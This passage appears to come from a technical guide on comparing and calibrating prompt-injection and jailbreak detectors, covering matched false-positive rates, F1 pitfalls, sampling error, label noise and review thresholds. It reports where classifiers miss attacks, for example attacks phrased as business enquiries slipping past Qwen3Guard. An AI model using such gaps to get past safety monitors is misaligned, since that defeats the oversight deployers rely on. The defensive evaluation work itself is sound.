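LLM Guard is the weakest of these four detectors in three columns and the strongest in the fourth. Its rate of 0.3% is one detected attack out of 339. This low rate reflects the harmless texts at least as much as the attacks, because ProtectAI v2 scores many NotInject sentences very high, and a threshold that flags only 5% of them has to lie above the scores of almost all the attacks. Each collection changes both the attacks and the harmless texts, so the table cannot separate the two effects. DeBERTa's 60.0% is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of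 37 points over three training runs.

Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. On the collection with NotInject, the word-based model has the best F1, averaged over attacks and harmless texts. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it detects 23% of the attacks, while DeBERTa detects 35%.

A deployer using a finished classifier cannot hold a dataset out of its training to use as a test. Public test prompts may already be in the training data, and the vendor may not disclose this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared results on 1,300 public prompts with results on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the ten models overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

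These accuracies are not quite comparable, because more than a third of the public prompts are harmless and nearly all the new ones are attacks. Young's overall results for harmful and harmless prompts allow rough estimates of the detection rates. Qwen3Guard detected about 90% of public attacks and about a third of new ones, so its drop in accuracy reflects a real drop in detection. Granite-Guardian detected about half of the attacks in each set. Its small gap is therefore weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, especially as it classified only 65.7% of the harmless prompts correctly.

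Qwen3Guard's detection rate may have dropped because the model had trained on the public prompts, or because the new attacks were harder. Young wrote many of the new attacks in professional language, for example as business or research enquiries, whereas many public prompts are openly harmful. Young acknowledges that the comparison cannot prove that the models had trained on the public prompts. A fairer test would use new prompts that match the public ones in topic and style. If detection still dropped, memorised wording would be the more likely cause. A deployer can partly approximate this test with datasets published after the classifier's release, though their prompts may not match the public ones in topic and style.

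None of these tests covers attackers who adapt to the classifier, and a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks puts no bound on the detection rate against such attackers.

### What the test counts as an attack

The detection rate depends on which texts in the test set are labelled as attacks. Biswas initially used all the injected instructions in BIPIA, and the classifiers gave the injected documents about the same scores as the harmless ones. Many of these instructions were ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book. A classifier that gives such a text a low score is arguably right, so Biswas removed these categories before calculating the miss rates reported above. If other benchmarks that use BIPIA keep these categories, their detection rates for indirect attacks will be too low.

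Labelling harmless instructions as attacks would also be defensible. An application that summarises emails, for example, should not follow an instruction in an email to recommend a book. Deployers need a test whose attack label matches what they want to block, whether that is every instruction from outside material or only the damaging ones.

A detection rate can also depend on whether the labels mark attempts or harmful results. Most datasets label attempts, and many attempts fail. If a classifier mainly misses attempts that would have failed anyway, its detection rate understates the protection it provides. Biswas found no sign of this after running the 210 injections in documents on two small Qwen models that had no other defence. The injections succeeded 41% of the time on one model and 43% on the other. ProtectAI v2 missed 68% of all the injections and 64% of those that worked on the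 larger model. In this test, the detection rate for attempts was therefore a reasonable guide to the detection rate for successful attacks.

That need not hold elsewhere, because attack families differ in how often they succeed. Here is a fictional example with 1,000 attempts:

| Family | Attempts | Success rate without a classifier | Detection rate | Successful attacks | Successful attacks caught |
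|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old jailbreak templates | 900 | 1% | 95% | 9 | 8.55 |
| Newer attacks | 100 | 40% | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 87.5% | 49 | 16.55 |

The classifier catches 87.5% of the attempts but only about 34% of the attacks that would have succeeded. A publisher could report either figure as the detection rate. The first is useful for forecasting alerts, and the second for estimating how much harm the classifier prevents.

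Counting successful attacks is harder than counting attempts, because someone has to judge whether the model's reply was harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labeled harmful and found that only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful replies prevented. When a vendor claims that its classifier blocks a certain percentage of successful attacks, a deployer should ask which model the attacks succeeded against and who judged the replies. A more robust model would resist some of those attacks without a classifier, so the percentage could be quite different for that model.

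## Comparing two tools on equal terms

To compare two safety classifiers fairly, a deployer has to run both on the same texts, without leaving both at their default thresholds. Deployers often start with each vendor's F1, but those figures come from different texts, so they may reflect the test sets more than the tools.

Suppose a deployer tests two (fictional) tools on the same 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, with both at their defaults:

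| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 8% | 92.0% | 0.920 |
| B | 80% | 1% | 98.8% | 0.884 |

A has the higher F1, but it flags eight times as many harmless texts as B. To compare the tools at the same false-positive rate, the deployer raises A's threshold until A also flags only ten of the 1,000 harmless texts. A's detection rate then drops to 62% and its F1 to 0.761, so B catches 180 more attacks than A.

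A's lead over B came from its vendor's choice of default threshold. In a million requests with 1,000 attacks, A at its default would catch 120 more attacks than B and raise about 70,000 more false alarms. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign requests, A would still catch 120 more attacks but raise only about 70 more false alarms, which looks like a good trade.

Two operating points are matched if they have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless texts. A deployer who must reach a certain detection rate can match the detection rates instead and compare the false-positive rates. Without matching, one tool is clearly better only if it has both a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate, and even then only at those two thresholds.

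In *PIDS-Bench*, ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 0.904 at its default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.002, the value that maximised F1 on the validation data, raised F1 on the test data to 0.929 but also raised the share of hard benign texts flagged from 21.6% to 32.2%. A rival with an F1 of 0.92 would beat ProtectAI v2 at the default threshold but lose to it at 0.002. Shire and Kim tuned the thresholds of the detectors they trained but ran ready-made ones at their defaults, so they do not compare F1 or false-positive rates between the two groups.

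### Curves that cross

Matching at 1% doesn't settle which tool is better at other rates. These are the detection rates of A and B at five matched false-positive rates:

| False-positive rate | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48% | 74% |
| 1% | 62% | 80% |
| 2% | 74% | 83% |
| 4% | 85% | 85% |
| 8% | 92% | 87% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of 4%. B is better for a deployer who can tolerate few false alarms, and A for one who can accept 8%. A would probably have the higher AUROC, because 96% of the curve's width lies to the right of the crossing. An average lead of just over half a percentage point there would be enough, even though A is worse at every rate below 4%.

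The ranking of the two language models that Shire and Kim trained reverses between operating points when hard benign texts serve as the harmless set. At a threshold of 0.5, both catch nearly 99% of attacks, judging by their F1 and false-positive rates on the test data, but DeBERTa is ahead because it flags 38.3% of the hard benign texts and DistilBERT flags 47.0%. When at most 5% of the hard benign texts may be flagged, DistilBERT still catches 78.9% of attacks, while DeBERTa catches less than half at any threshold within that limit.

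Shire and Kim also report a reversal in partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates below 10%. DeBERTa scores 0.850 and DistilBERT 0.937. These scores are hard to reconcile with their other results, in which DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary texts and DistilBERT catches 96.3%. A detector that catches 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate catches at least that share at every rate from 1% to 10%, so its partial AUROC should be at least 0.886. The detection rate at the intended false-positive rate is easier to check than partial AUROC and more relevant to the decision.

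Because curves can cross, the deployer should choose the false-positive rate before seeing the results. Otherwise they could easily pick a rate at which a favoured tool performs better.

### What has to be the same

Both tools need to run on the same attacks and harmless texts, from the same revision of each dataset. Several other conditions can change the ranking just as much.

A fair comparison depends partly on the label mapping, the rule that turns a tool's output into a flag. In Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails*, one classifier returns a severity from 0 to 7, another returns one of three severity levels, and several give a plain yes or no. A tool with three levels has two possible false-positive rates, depending on whether the middle level counts as a flag. The dataset's labels need a similar rule. ToxicChat, for example, has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking, so a tester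 has to decide whether a jailbreak that isn't toxic counts as a positive.

The unit matters too, because a rate can apply to a message, a document or a whole session. As calculated earlier, a tool with a 1% false-positive rate per segment could flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-segment documents. It would then flag more of them than a rival with a published false-positive rate of 5% per document.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of defences against jailbreaks, notes that a transformer-based guardrail can only handle prompts up to its maximum token length. Shire and Kim set that limit at 256 tokens for DistilBERT and 512 for DeBERTa. Truncation at 256 tokens would remove an injection that starts at token 300 from DistilBERT's input. It would also leave less text that could trigger a false alarm, so truncation can lower both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.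 A tester can either split long texts so that both tools process the full text, or truncate them exactly as the deployer's system would.

The tester should also record the version of each tool, since a vendor can retrain a model without renaming the product. For an LLM used as a classifier, the version includes the prompt.

Finally, both thresholds have to be set by the same rule, such as choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate that flags at most 1% of these harmless texts. Some tools, such as Azure's Prompt Shields, have no adjustable threshold, so a fair test would measure their false-positive rate and then adjust the other tool's threshold to match it. NeuralTrust could have done this in its comparison by raising its detector's threshold until it flagged as few of the 10,800 harmless prompts as Prompt Shields did.

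### A registry of comparable scores

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail package, which the company presents in *Introducing any-guardrail*, implements several of these conditions. It gives different safety classifiers a common interface and includes a registry of benchmark scores. The documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains when scores may appear side by side.

Every score belongs to a "cohort", defined by the dataset and its revision, the label mapping, the metric, the threshold policy and the harness (the code that ran the test). Two scores are comparable only if they belong to the same cohort. For example, the software separates results on the 1123 revision of ToxicChat from those on the 0124 revision. It also separates F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from "Optimal-F1", which uses the threshold that gives the highest F1. If a score is missing, the software prints a dash instead of a zero,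 so that an untested tool does not appear to have failed.

These rules prevent many bad comparisons, but they do not require matched false-positive rates. Two scores with the threshold policy "F1 at 0.5" can share a cohort even if that threshold gives one tool a false-positive rate of 1% and the other 8%. Under that policy, A and B in this section's first table would be comparable, with A ahead.

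Two further gaps appear in the registry's own example, an F1 of 0.91 that a classifier called deepset achieved on a dataset from the same developer. The entry carries a warning that the classifier was trained on this dataset, but the warning is attached to the individual result and not to the cohort, so the score could still appear in a column with scores from tools that were not trained on the data. The entry's harness is "published:model-card". If another vendor's entry had the same value, the software would treat the two harnesses as equal, although each vendor had run its own code. Each entry records its source, so a careful reader can catch both problems.

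### Matching a competitor's published rate

Many comparisons reuse a competitor's published figures instead of running its tool. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) try to make this kind of comparison fairer when assessing Gate, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. Gate is their own product, so they have an interest in the outcome.

The Gate evaluation covered 16 public datasets with 12,111 texts and used one threshold for all of them, chosen to give the highest F1 with at most 1% of the pooled harmless texts flagged. If a competitor had a published false-positive rate on one of the datasets, Gate's threshold was then moved to match that rate on the same dataset, and the scores were compared. This is clearly better than comparing tools at their default thresholds, but it requires a published rate to match, and Goehausen and Sousa found that published results included false-positive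 rates less often than any other measure.

Their comparison with Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, covers seven datasets. Two contain only harmless texts, where the false-positive rate is itself the result and there is nothing to match. These are the F1 scores on the other five:

| Dataset | Gate | Lakera Guard | False-positive rate used for Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 88.7% | 82.3% | 0.7%, as published for Lakera |
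| ilion-bench | 83.9% | 80.9% | 29.5%, as published for Lakera |
| GenTel, goal hijacking | 99.5% | 69.3% | 1%, assumed |
| GenTel, jailbreaking | 98.5% | 86.8% | 1%, assumed |
| GenTel, prompt leaking | 99.5% | 96.2% | 1%, assumed |

Only the first two rows compare the tools at matched false-positive rates. Lakera's rate on the GenTel datasets was unknown, so Goehausen and Sousa substituted 1% and marked the affected rows. Gate's largest lead, 30.2 points, is in one of those rows. Its leads in the matched rows are 6.4 and 3.0 points. The 6.4-point lead depends on a false-positive rate of 0.7%, which is about three of the dataset's roughly 400 harmless texts. The 3.0-point lead is at a false-positive rate that hardly any deployer would accept.

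Even these two rows are matched only if both tools were tested on the same harmless texts. Goehausen and Sousa did not rerun the competing tools, and they acknowledge that dataset versions, splits and preprocessing differ. A tool can need a very different threshold to reach the same false-positive rate on different harmless texts.

MTK, the jailbreak detector from *Beyond AUROC*, shows how large the error can be. On Llama 2, it caught 96.5% of attacks with a threshold set for 5% false positives on curated prompts, and 57.0% with one set for 5% on real users' prompts. Suppose a competitor has a published detection rate of 80% at 5% false positives, measured on real users' prompts. MTK's developers could describe the comparison as "matched at 5%" whether they set the threshold on curated prompts or on the competitor's own harmless prompts, but MTK would lead by 16.5 points in the first case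 and trail by 23 in the second.

Another weakness of Goehausen and Sousa's comparison with the best rival on each dataset is that it includes a matched result only when moving the threshold improves Gate's score, which makes Gate look better overall. On 125 texts from BIPIA, Gate's F1 was 80.2% at the common threshold, compared with 88.0% for a rival called JavelinGuard. With the threshold matched to JavelinGuard's false-positive rate of zero, Gate's F1 was 91.9%. This particular correction may be fair, because the common threshold was evidently stricter than necessary on this dataset. The paper states its rule for including matched results, so readers can at least discount them.

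### Rankings by average F1

Published rankings more often run every tool on the same texts without matching their operating points. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a recent example. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models are among those ranked, and says it conducted the analysis independently.

Every model classified the same 7,232 prompts, of which 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The XSTest prompts comprise 250 safe ones with alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. Artificial Analysis reduced every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", calculated F1 on each dataset and ranked the models by the unweighted average of the three scores.

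The datasets differ greatly in prevalence, which affects F1 even if a tool's two error rates stay the same. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. Take two more fictional tools. C catches 85% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of safe ones, and D catches 75% and flags 2%:

| Tool | F1 at ToxicChat's prevalence | F1 at XSTest's prevalence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
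| C | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

D does better on one dataset and C on the other, although each tool's rates are the same on both. The average puts D slightly ahead, but adding a dataset with many unsafe prompts would reverse the order. The ranking therefore depends on a trade-off between misses and false alarms that comes from the choice of datasets rather than from a deployer's decision.

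A test set made up mostly of attacks raises F1. In Goehausen and Sousa's collection, a classifier that flagged every text would have an F1 of 84%. Gate's F1 was 97.4% at the threshold with 1.0% false positives and 98.7% at the threshold with 4.2%. A ranking by F1 would therefore favor the second threshold, despite its false-positive rate being about four times as high.

Artificial Analysis also plots the share of unsafe prompts caught against the share of safe prompts allowed, and advises deployers to choose according to which error is worse for them. That plot is more useful than the average. A deployer can prefer a model that is better on both axes, at least on these texts. But when each model is better on one axis, as with C and D, binary verdicts can't show which would do better if their detection rates or false-positive rates were matched.

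Results also differ because the models received different instructions. Some models ran with their built-in prompt, others with their vendor's template, and several needed a written policy, which Artificial Analysis supplied. Its policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models treats a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe. If a dataset's annotators labelled a request for such a scene toxic, the model would lose points for following its instructions. Artificial Analysis published all the prompts, so others can test how much the wording matters.

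GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built from 40 datasets, also ranks models by F1. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's own Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, with scores of 85% and 86% for the best four. A deployer could easily mistake those scores for evidence of few false alarms, but F1 doesn't measure the false-positive rate. Young found that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, third on GuardBench at the time, classified only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly, a false-positive rate of about 34%. The two tests used different prompts, so the results don't contradict each other.

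Recall can rank models only if their false-positive rates are held at the same level, because a model that flags everything would have perfect recall. Some comparisons still focus on one type of error. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tests 14 models on 79,331 samples, calls recall the critical metric because missing harmful content is the greater risk. This may be true for some deployers, but recall alone doesn't show how much harmless content a model flags.

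### How much of a difference could be chance

Every published rate comes from a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different rate. For a rate p measured on n independent texts, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

NeuralTrust's false-positive rate of 2.3% on 10,800 harmless prompts has an interval of about 2.0% to 2.6%. That interval reflects only sampling error. Differences between NeuralTrust's prompts and a deployer's traffic can shift the rate by much more.

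The formula is unreliable when there are very few errors. With no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. A common substitute in that case is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n. A tool that flags none of the 339 NotInject sentences could still have a true rate as high as about 0.9% on sentences of that kind.

Setting a threshold adds its own error. Biswas set thresholds for 1% false positives on 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four of them. If the threshold sits at the fourth-highest of 399 scores, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 396, and 95% of that distribution lies between roughly 0.3% and 2.2%. Two tools matched at 1% on so few texts could have true rates of 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000 harmless texts, the threshold would depend on about 100 of them, and the range would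 narrow to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

The difference between two tools has an interval too, and running both on the same attacks can make it much narrower. Suppose one tool catches 800 of 1,000 attacks and another 820. What matters is how many attacks only one of them catches:

| Caught only by the first tool | Caught only by the second tool | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
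| 140 | 160 | 2 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

In the first row, the tools agree on 940 attacks, and the second tool's lead is probably real. In the second row, they disagree on 300, and the lead could easily be chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the published rates of 80% and 82% alone, so anyone comparing tools should keep the verdicts on individual texts. Those verdicts also show whether the two tools miss different attacks and might work well together.

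The way an interval is calculated can also make it too narrow. Goehausen and Sousa compared Gate's F1 of 84.5% on the 400 texts of ilion-bench with published scores based on 380 texts. To allow for the difference in size, they repeatedly drew 380 of their 400 results and found that 95% of the F1 scores lay between about 83.7% and 85.4%. This range is too narrow because it shows how much the score changes when 20 texts are left out, not how much it would vary on new texts. Correcting for the overlap between samples, assuming no draw used a text twice, widens the range to about 81% to 88%. Lakera's score of 80.9% is well outside the original range but at the lower edge of the corrected one, and it has sampling error of its own.

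### Repeated attacks and wrong labels

These intervals assume that each text is separate evidence, which is often untrue of attacks. Many collections contain dozens of variants of one template, and a tool that misses one variant will probably miss the others. If the attacks come in groups of m variants, and r is the correlation between a tool's results within a group, the effective number of attacks is:

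n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 1,000 attacks in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 between results within each group, the test is as informative as about 95 independent attacks. If a tool always catches or misses a whole group, the test is only as informative as 50. The interval around a detection rate of 80% would then be about 67% to 89%, instead of the 77% to 82% that the formula gives for 1,000 independent attacks.

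Near-duplicates also inflate the detection rate when some of them are in the training data. Shire and Kim avoid this by keeping every paraphrase or disguised version of a text in the same part of the data. Goehausen and Sousa look for near-duplicates automatically by cutting each text into overlapping runs of five characters and grouping texts that share at least 80% of their distinct runs. However, they use these groups only for a side check, and their headline results come from a split that ignores them. They also concede that their method will miss heavy paraphrases and translations.

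Near-identical texts can make a test easier even when the training and test data don't overlap. An LLM generated nearly a quarter of the PIDS-Bench test set as variants of other examples. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on those texts and 0.983 on the rest, so the combined figure understates the errors a deployer should expect on more varied text.

Wrong labels distort detection rates most at strict false-positive rates. Suppose a test has 1,000 texts labelled harmless, of which 15 are really attacks. A perfect detector scores every attack above every harmless text, so those 15 get the highest scores of the 1,000. A false-positive rate of 1% allows only ten flags among the 1,000, so the threshold has to be above the scores of five of the mislabelled attacks. If the 15 scores are typical of attacks, that threshold misses about a third of all attacks, and the perfect detector's published detection rate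 is only 67%. A weaker detector that gives some of the 15 low scores would lose less of its detection rate, so wrong labels can make the weaker detector look better.

A labelling error rate of 1.5% is realistic. When Shire and Kim checked 200 of their hard benign texts, the first annotator found three that were not clearly harmless. The two annotators disagreed about only one text, and the paper reports a resulting error rate of 0.5%, with an interval of 0.1% to 2.8%. Labelling errors at that rate hardly affect a false-positive rate of 31%, but they would make a 1% target on the same texts unreliable. Before comparing tools at a strict false-positive rate, a tester should read the highest-scoring harmless texts, because those few texts determine the threshold.

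### Thresholds tuned on the test set

A tester who picks the threshold and measures the rates on the same texts gets results that are slightly too good. If the threshold is chosen to flag exactly 1% of the test set's harmless texts, the 1% is guaranteed on that set and is not evidence about other texts. Picking the threshold with the highest F1 also inflates the F1, because the threshold is fitted to chance features of the sample. Goehausen and Sousa admit that their matched comparisons reuse the test texts in this way. The effect is probably small on their datasets of 1,000 texts and larger on the 125 texts from BIPIA.

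The comparison is particularly unfair if only one tool's threshold is tuned on the test set, for example when a vendor tunes its own tool and leaves its rivals at their defaults. A fair test splits the harmless texts in two, sets both thresholds on one half and measures both tools on the other. The measured false-positive rates will then differ a little, and the tester should publish them next to the detection rates. If one tool has a rate of 0.8% and the other 1.3%, readers can see that the second had a slight advantage.

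A threshold chosen on separate tuning data can still vary widely between training runs. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's ranged from 0.112 to 0.664. The word-based model came out the same in every run, so its threshold was always 0.518.

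DeBERTa's F1 on the test data had a standard deviation of only 0.001. Most of the model's scores are near zero or one, so thresholds anywhere in between flag almost the same texts and have almost the same F1. Which threshold has the highest F1 then depends on a handful of validation texts. The same thing happened with Gate, whose thresholds over five splits of the data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Only the F1 scores are tightly clustered, although Goehausen and Sousa describe the thresholds that way.

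A threshold of 0.9 in one tool is therefore not necessarily stricter than a threshold of 0.1 in another, or even in another training run of the same model. This is another reason to match tools by false-positive rate rather than by threshold.

Although their F1 scores were similar, the runs also differed more widely in how many security-related prompts from public collections they flagged. With tuned thresholds, DeBERTa flagged an average of 32.8% of these prompts, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With a threshold of 0.5 in every run, the average was 31.4% and the standard deviation was 5.3 points, so most of the variation came from training rather than the choice of threshold. If two tools differ by five points on such prompts, retraining one of them could be enough to change which ranks first.

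## Setting a threshold on local traffic and keeping it valid

Deployers can use published rates to help choose a tool, but they should set the threshold using their own traffic. Some vendors do this calibration for their customers. Goehausen and Sousa, whose product competes with Lakera's, note that Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2% comes from an internal benchmark and from tuning the detector for each customer. A customer who skips the tuning should not expect that rate.

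### From a trial run to enforcement

The deployer first runs the classifier on live traffic without acting on its flags, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their shadow deployment. The trial should last long enough to include traffic that comes only at weekends or at the end of a month. The software should store each text with its score, its session and the classifier's version, because the deployer can't work out from verdicts alone what another threshold would have flagged. Existing safeguards have to stay on because the new classifier provides no protection during the trial.

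The deployer then draws a random sample from all the texts the classifier scored, not just the flagged ones. Reviewers need to label only a small part of the sample, because the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless texts. Suppose the sample has 10,000 texts and the target false-positive rate is 1%. Reviewers can sort the texts by score and read from the top until they have found 99 harmless ones. If they also find nine attacks, they stop after 108 texts, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. The unread texts may include an attack or two, but that hardly changes the total number of harmless texts.

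Removing the nine attacks leaves a calibration set of 9,991 harmless texts, and the threshold is the 99th-highest score among them. As calculated earlier, with a sample of this size the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.8% and 1.2% through chance alone.

Leaving the attacks in would do little harm at a target of 1%. The threshold would flag 100 texts, 91 of them harmless, for a false-positive rate of 0.91%. But at a target of 0.1%, it would flag only ten texts, nine of which could be attacks. The threshold would then lie among the attacks' scores, and the classifier would miss many attacks that score just below it.

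The opposite mistake is to remove high-scoring texts without reading them. Leong (2026) did this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* when assembling harmless traffic to test a monitor. Discarding everything that scored above 0.5 removed 62% of the creative-writing prompts. If a deployer calibrated on what remained, a threshold of 0.5 would appear to cause no false alarms, but in deployment it would flag most creative-writing requests. Some of the discarded prompts may have been harmful, and only reading them would show how many.

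One threshold may not suit all of a deployer's traffic. Goehausen and Sousa check this by finding the threshold that gives the target false-positive rate on each of their datasets, then measuring how widely these thresholds spread around the common one. A deployer can do the same for each language, customer or input type, and set separate thresholds if the spread is wide.

The deployer should then test the threshold on later traffic, because a second sample from the same weeks would share whatever was unusual about them. Suppose reviewers label another 10,000 requests from the following month. The false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points in each sample, so a new rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3% is compatible with the 1% target. If the new rate is 1.8%, the deployer should find out which texts caused the increase before enforcing anything. The compatible range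 is wider if a few users wrote many of the texts.

Enforcement can start with the checks that have caused the fewest false alarms. prodnull's *Evaluation Results*, which documents an open-source detector, lists several rules that look for suspicious sequences of actions by coding agents. One raised five false alarms in 208,127 real sessions (0.0024%), and the project sets it to "Enforce". The deployer should check the false-positive rate again soon after enforcement begins, because people whose requests fail will rephrase them, and the trial did not include those rephrased requests.

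### When a lower threshold pays off

Many deployers adopt a target false-positive rate of 1%. Goehausen and Sousa justify their 1% limit by alert fatigue, arguing that operators start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. But reviewers get tired from the number of alerts, and a 1% rate produces ten false alarms in a thousand requests and about ten thousand in a million. Deployers can set a better target by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed detections.

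Let a be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a missed attack. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the expected cost per text is:

π(1 − d)m + (1 − π)fa

Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by Δd and the false-positive rate by Δf. It saves πΔd × m in missed attacks and adds (1 − π)Δf × a in false alarms. The lower threshold is therefore cheaper if:

Δd ÷ Δf > (1 − π) ÷ π × a ÷ m

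The left side is the slope of the ROC curve between the two operating points. On a smooth curve, this slope falls as the threshold drops, so a deployer should keep lowering the threshold until the slope no longer exceeds the right side.

Lowering the threshold of NeuralTrust's jailbreak detector from 0.95 to 0.65 raises the detection rate by 1.3 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 0.6, a ratio of 2.17. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak, there are 999 benign prompts for each jailbreak, so the lower threshold adds about 461 false alarms (999 ÷ 2.17) for each extra jailbreak it catches. The change is worthwhile only if missing a jailbreak is worse than raising that many false alarms. If each false alarm takes one minute to review, that is nearly eight hours of reviewer time per extra jailbreak caught.

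The published table also has a row for 0.85, and that threshold is sometimes better than both of the others. These are the total costs for the million requests with 1,000 attacks, counted in false alarms:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | **29,779** | 30,977 | 34,473 |
| 600 false alarms | 73,779 | **70,977** | 71,973 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 108,979 | 102,977 | **101,973** |

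If a miss is 600 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 0.65 is better than 0.95, as the rule predicts, but 0.85 is better than both. Applying the rule to one step at a time avoids overlooking the better threshold in between. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm, and lowering it from 0.85 to 0.65 is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 800 times as bad. The rule also shows when the classifier isn't worth running at all. A threshold of 0.95 is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

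These break-even points depend heavily on prevalence. For the move from 0.95 to 0.65, the break-even is about 46 false alarms at 1 attack in 100, 461 at 1 in 1,000 and about 4,600 at 1 in 10,000. A deployer who knows the prevalence only to within a factor of ten therefore knows the break-even only to within a factor of ten.

The harm from a miss is also easy to overestimate, because m is an average over all missed attacks, including those that would have failed anyway. If one missed attack in twenty succeeds and the rest do no harm, a successful attack would have to do as much harm as 9,220 false alarms to justify the move to 0.65. The rates are uncertain too, since they come from NeuralTrust's test set. The rule is most useful for ruling out thresholds that could be justified only by implausible estimates of harm.

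Sometimes the threshold set by the rule would flag more requests than reviewers can read. If a service handles 100,000 requests a day and its team can read 200 alerts a day, the threshold can flag at most 0.2% of traffic, however harmful a miss would be.

### Separate thresholds for review and blocking

A deployer can set one threshold for sending a text to review and a higher one for blocking it outright. The cost rule gives the review threshold when *a* is set to the cost of a review. The blocking threshold depends on the share of texts in a given score range that are attacks.

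Let p be the share of attacks among those texts, r the cost of a review and b the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless text. If reviewers are always right, reviewing a text costs r, and blocking it without review costs (1 − p)b on average. Blocking is cheaper if:

p > 1 − r ÷ b

If a wrongful block costs ten times as much as a review, the deployer should block automatically only where more than 90% of the blocked texts would be attacks. In the million-request example, only 4.2% of the texts that score 0.95 or more are attacks. Blocking them automatically would be cheaper than reviewing them only if a wrongful block cost less than about 1.04 times as much as a review. That may be true for a chatbot whose users can rephrase, but it is unlikely to be true for an agent that abandons a half-finished task when blocked.

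Human review of all these alerts would take hundreds of hours, so some developers use a stronger classifier to review them. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. They set the second classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, but it used about 77% of the computing power because it processed all traffic, while the second processed only about 10%. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe that reads the chatbot's internal signals, and Anthropic says the whole system uses about 1% extra computing power.

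The first threshold has to be low because the system stops an attack only if both classifiers flag it. If the first catches 80% of attacks, the pair can't catch more than 80%, however good the second is. A false alarm at the first stage does less harm than a missed attack because it mainly adds a delay. In Goehausen and Sousa's detector, which also has two stages, about 90% of requests need only the first. The median request takes 53 milliseconds and the 95th percentile, which includes the second stage, is 571 milliseconds, so an unnecessary second check delays the user by about half a second.

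Deployers who use two thresholds should measure a false-positive rate for each. prodnull reports that its detector wrongly blocked 3.8% of 234 harmless samples and wrongly warned about another 18.4%. Only nine of the 52 false alarms were blocks, so the combined rate of 22.2% does not by itself show that the tool is unusable. Whether the other 43 matter depends on how much a warning disturbs the user.

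### Estimating how many attacks the classifier misses

The calibration set can help control the local false-positive rate, but it gives no information about the local detection rate. Reviewing the alerts shows how many attacks the classifier caught, but not how many it missed, because the missed attacks are in the unflagged traffic, which nobody reads.

In the million-request example, NeuralTrust's detector at a threshold of 0.85 misses 80 attacks among 976,103 unflagged requests. Reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 of these would find 0.8 attacks on average, and 44% of the time they would find none. At one minute per request, this would take 167 hours. Reviewers would have to read about 244,000 requests to find 20 of the missed attacks on average.

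A random review that finds no attacks still sets an upper limit on how many were missed. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 10,000 unflagged requests are attacks, or 293 in total. With 920 attacks caught, the detection rate is then at least 76%. If the review finds one attack, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 63% to almost 100%.

Two other ways of choosing what to read are more efficient. This table compares them with the random review:

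| Texts to read | Number of texts | Missed attacks found, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged requests | 10,000 | 0.8 |
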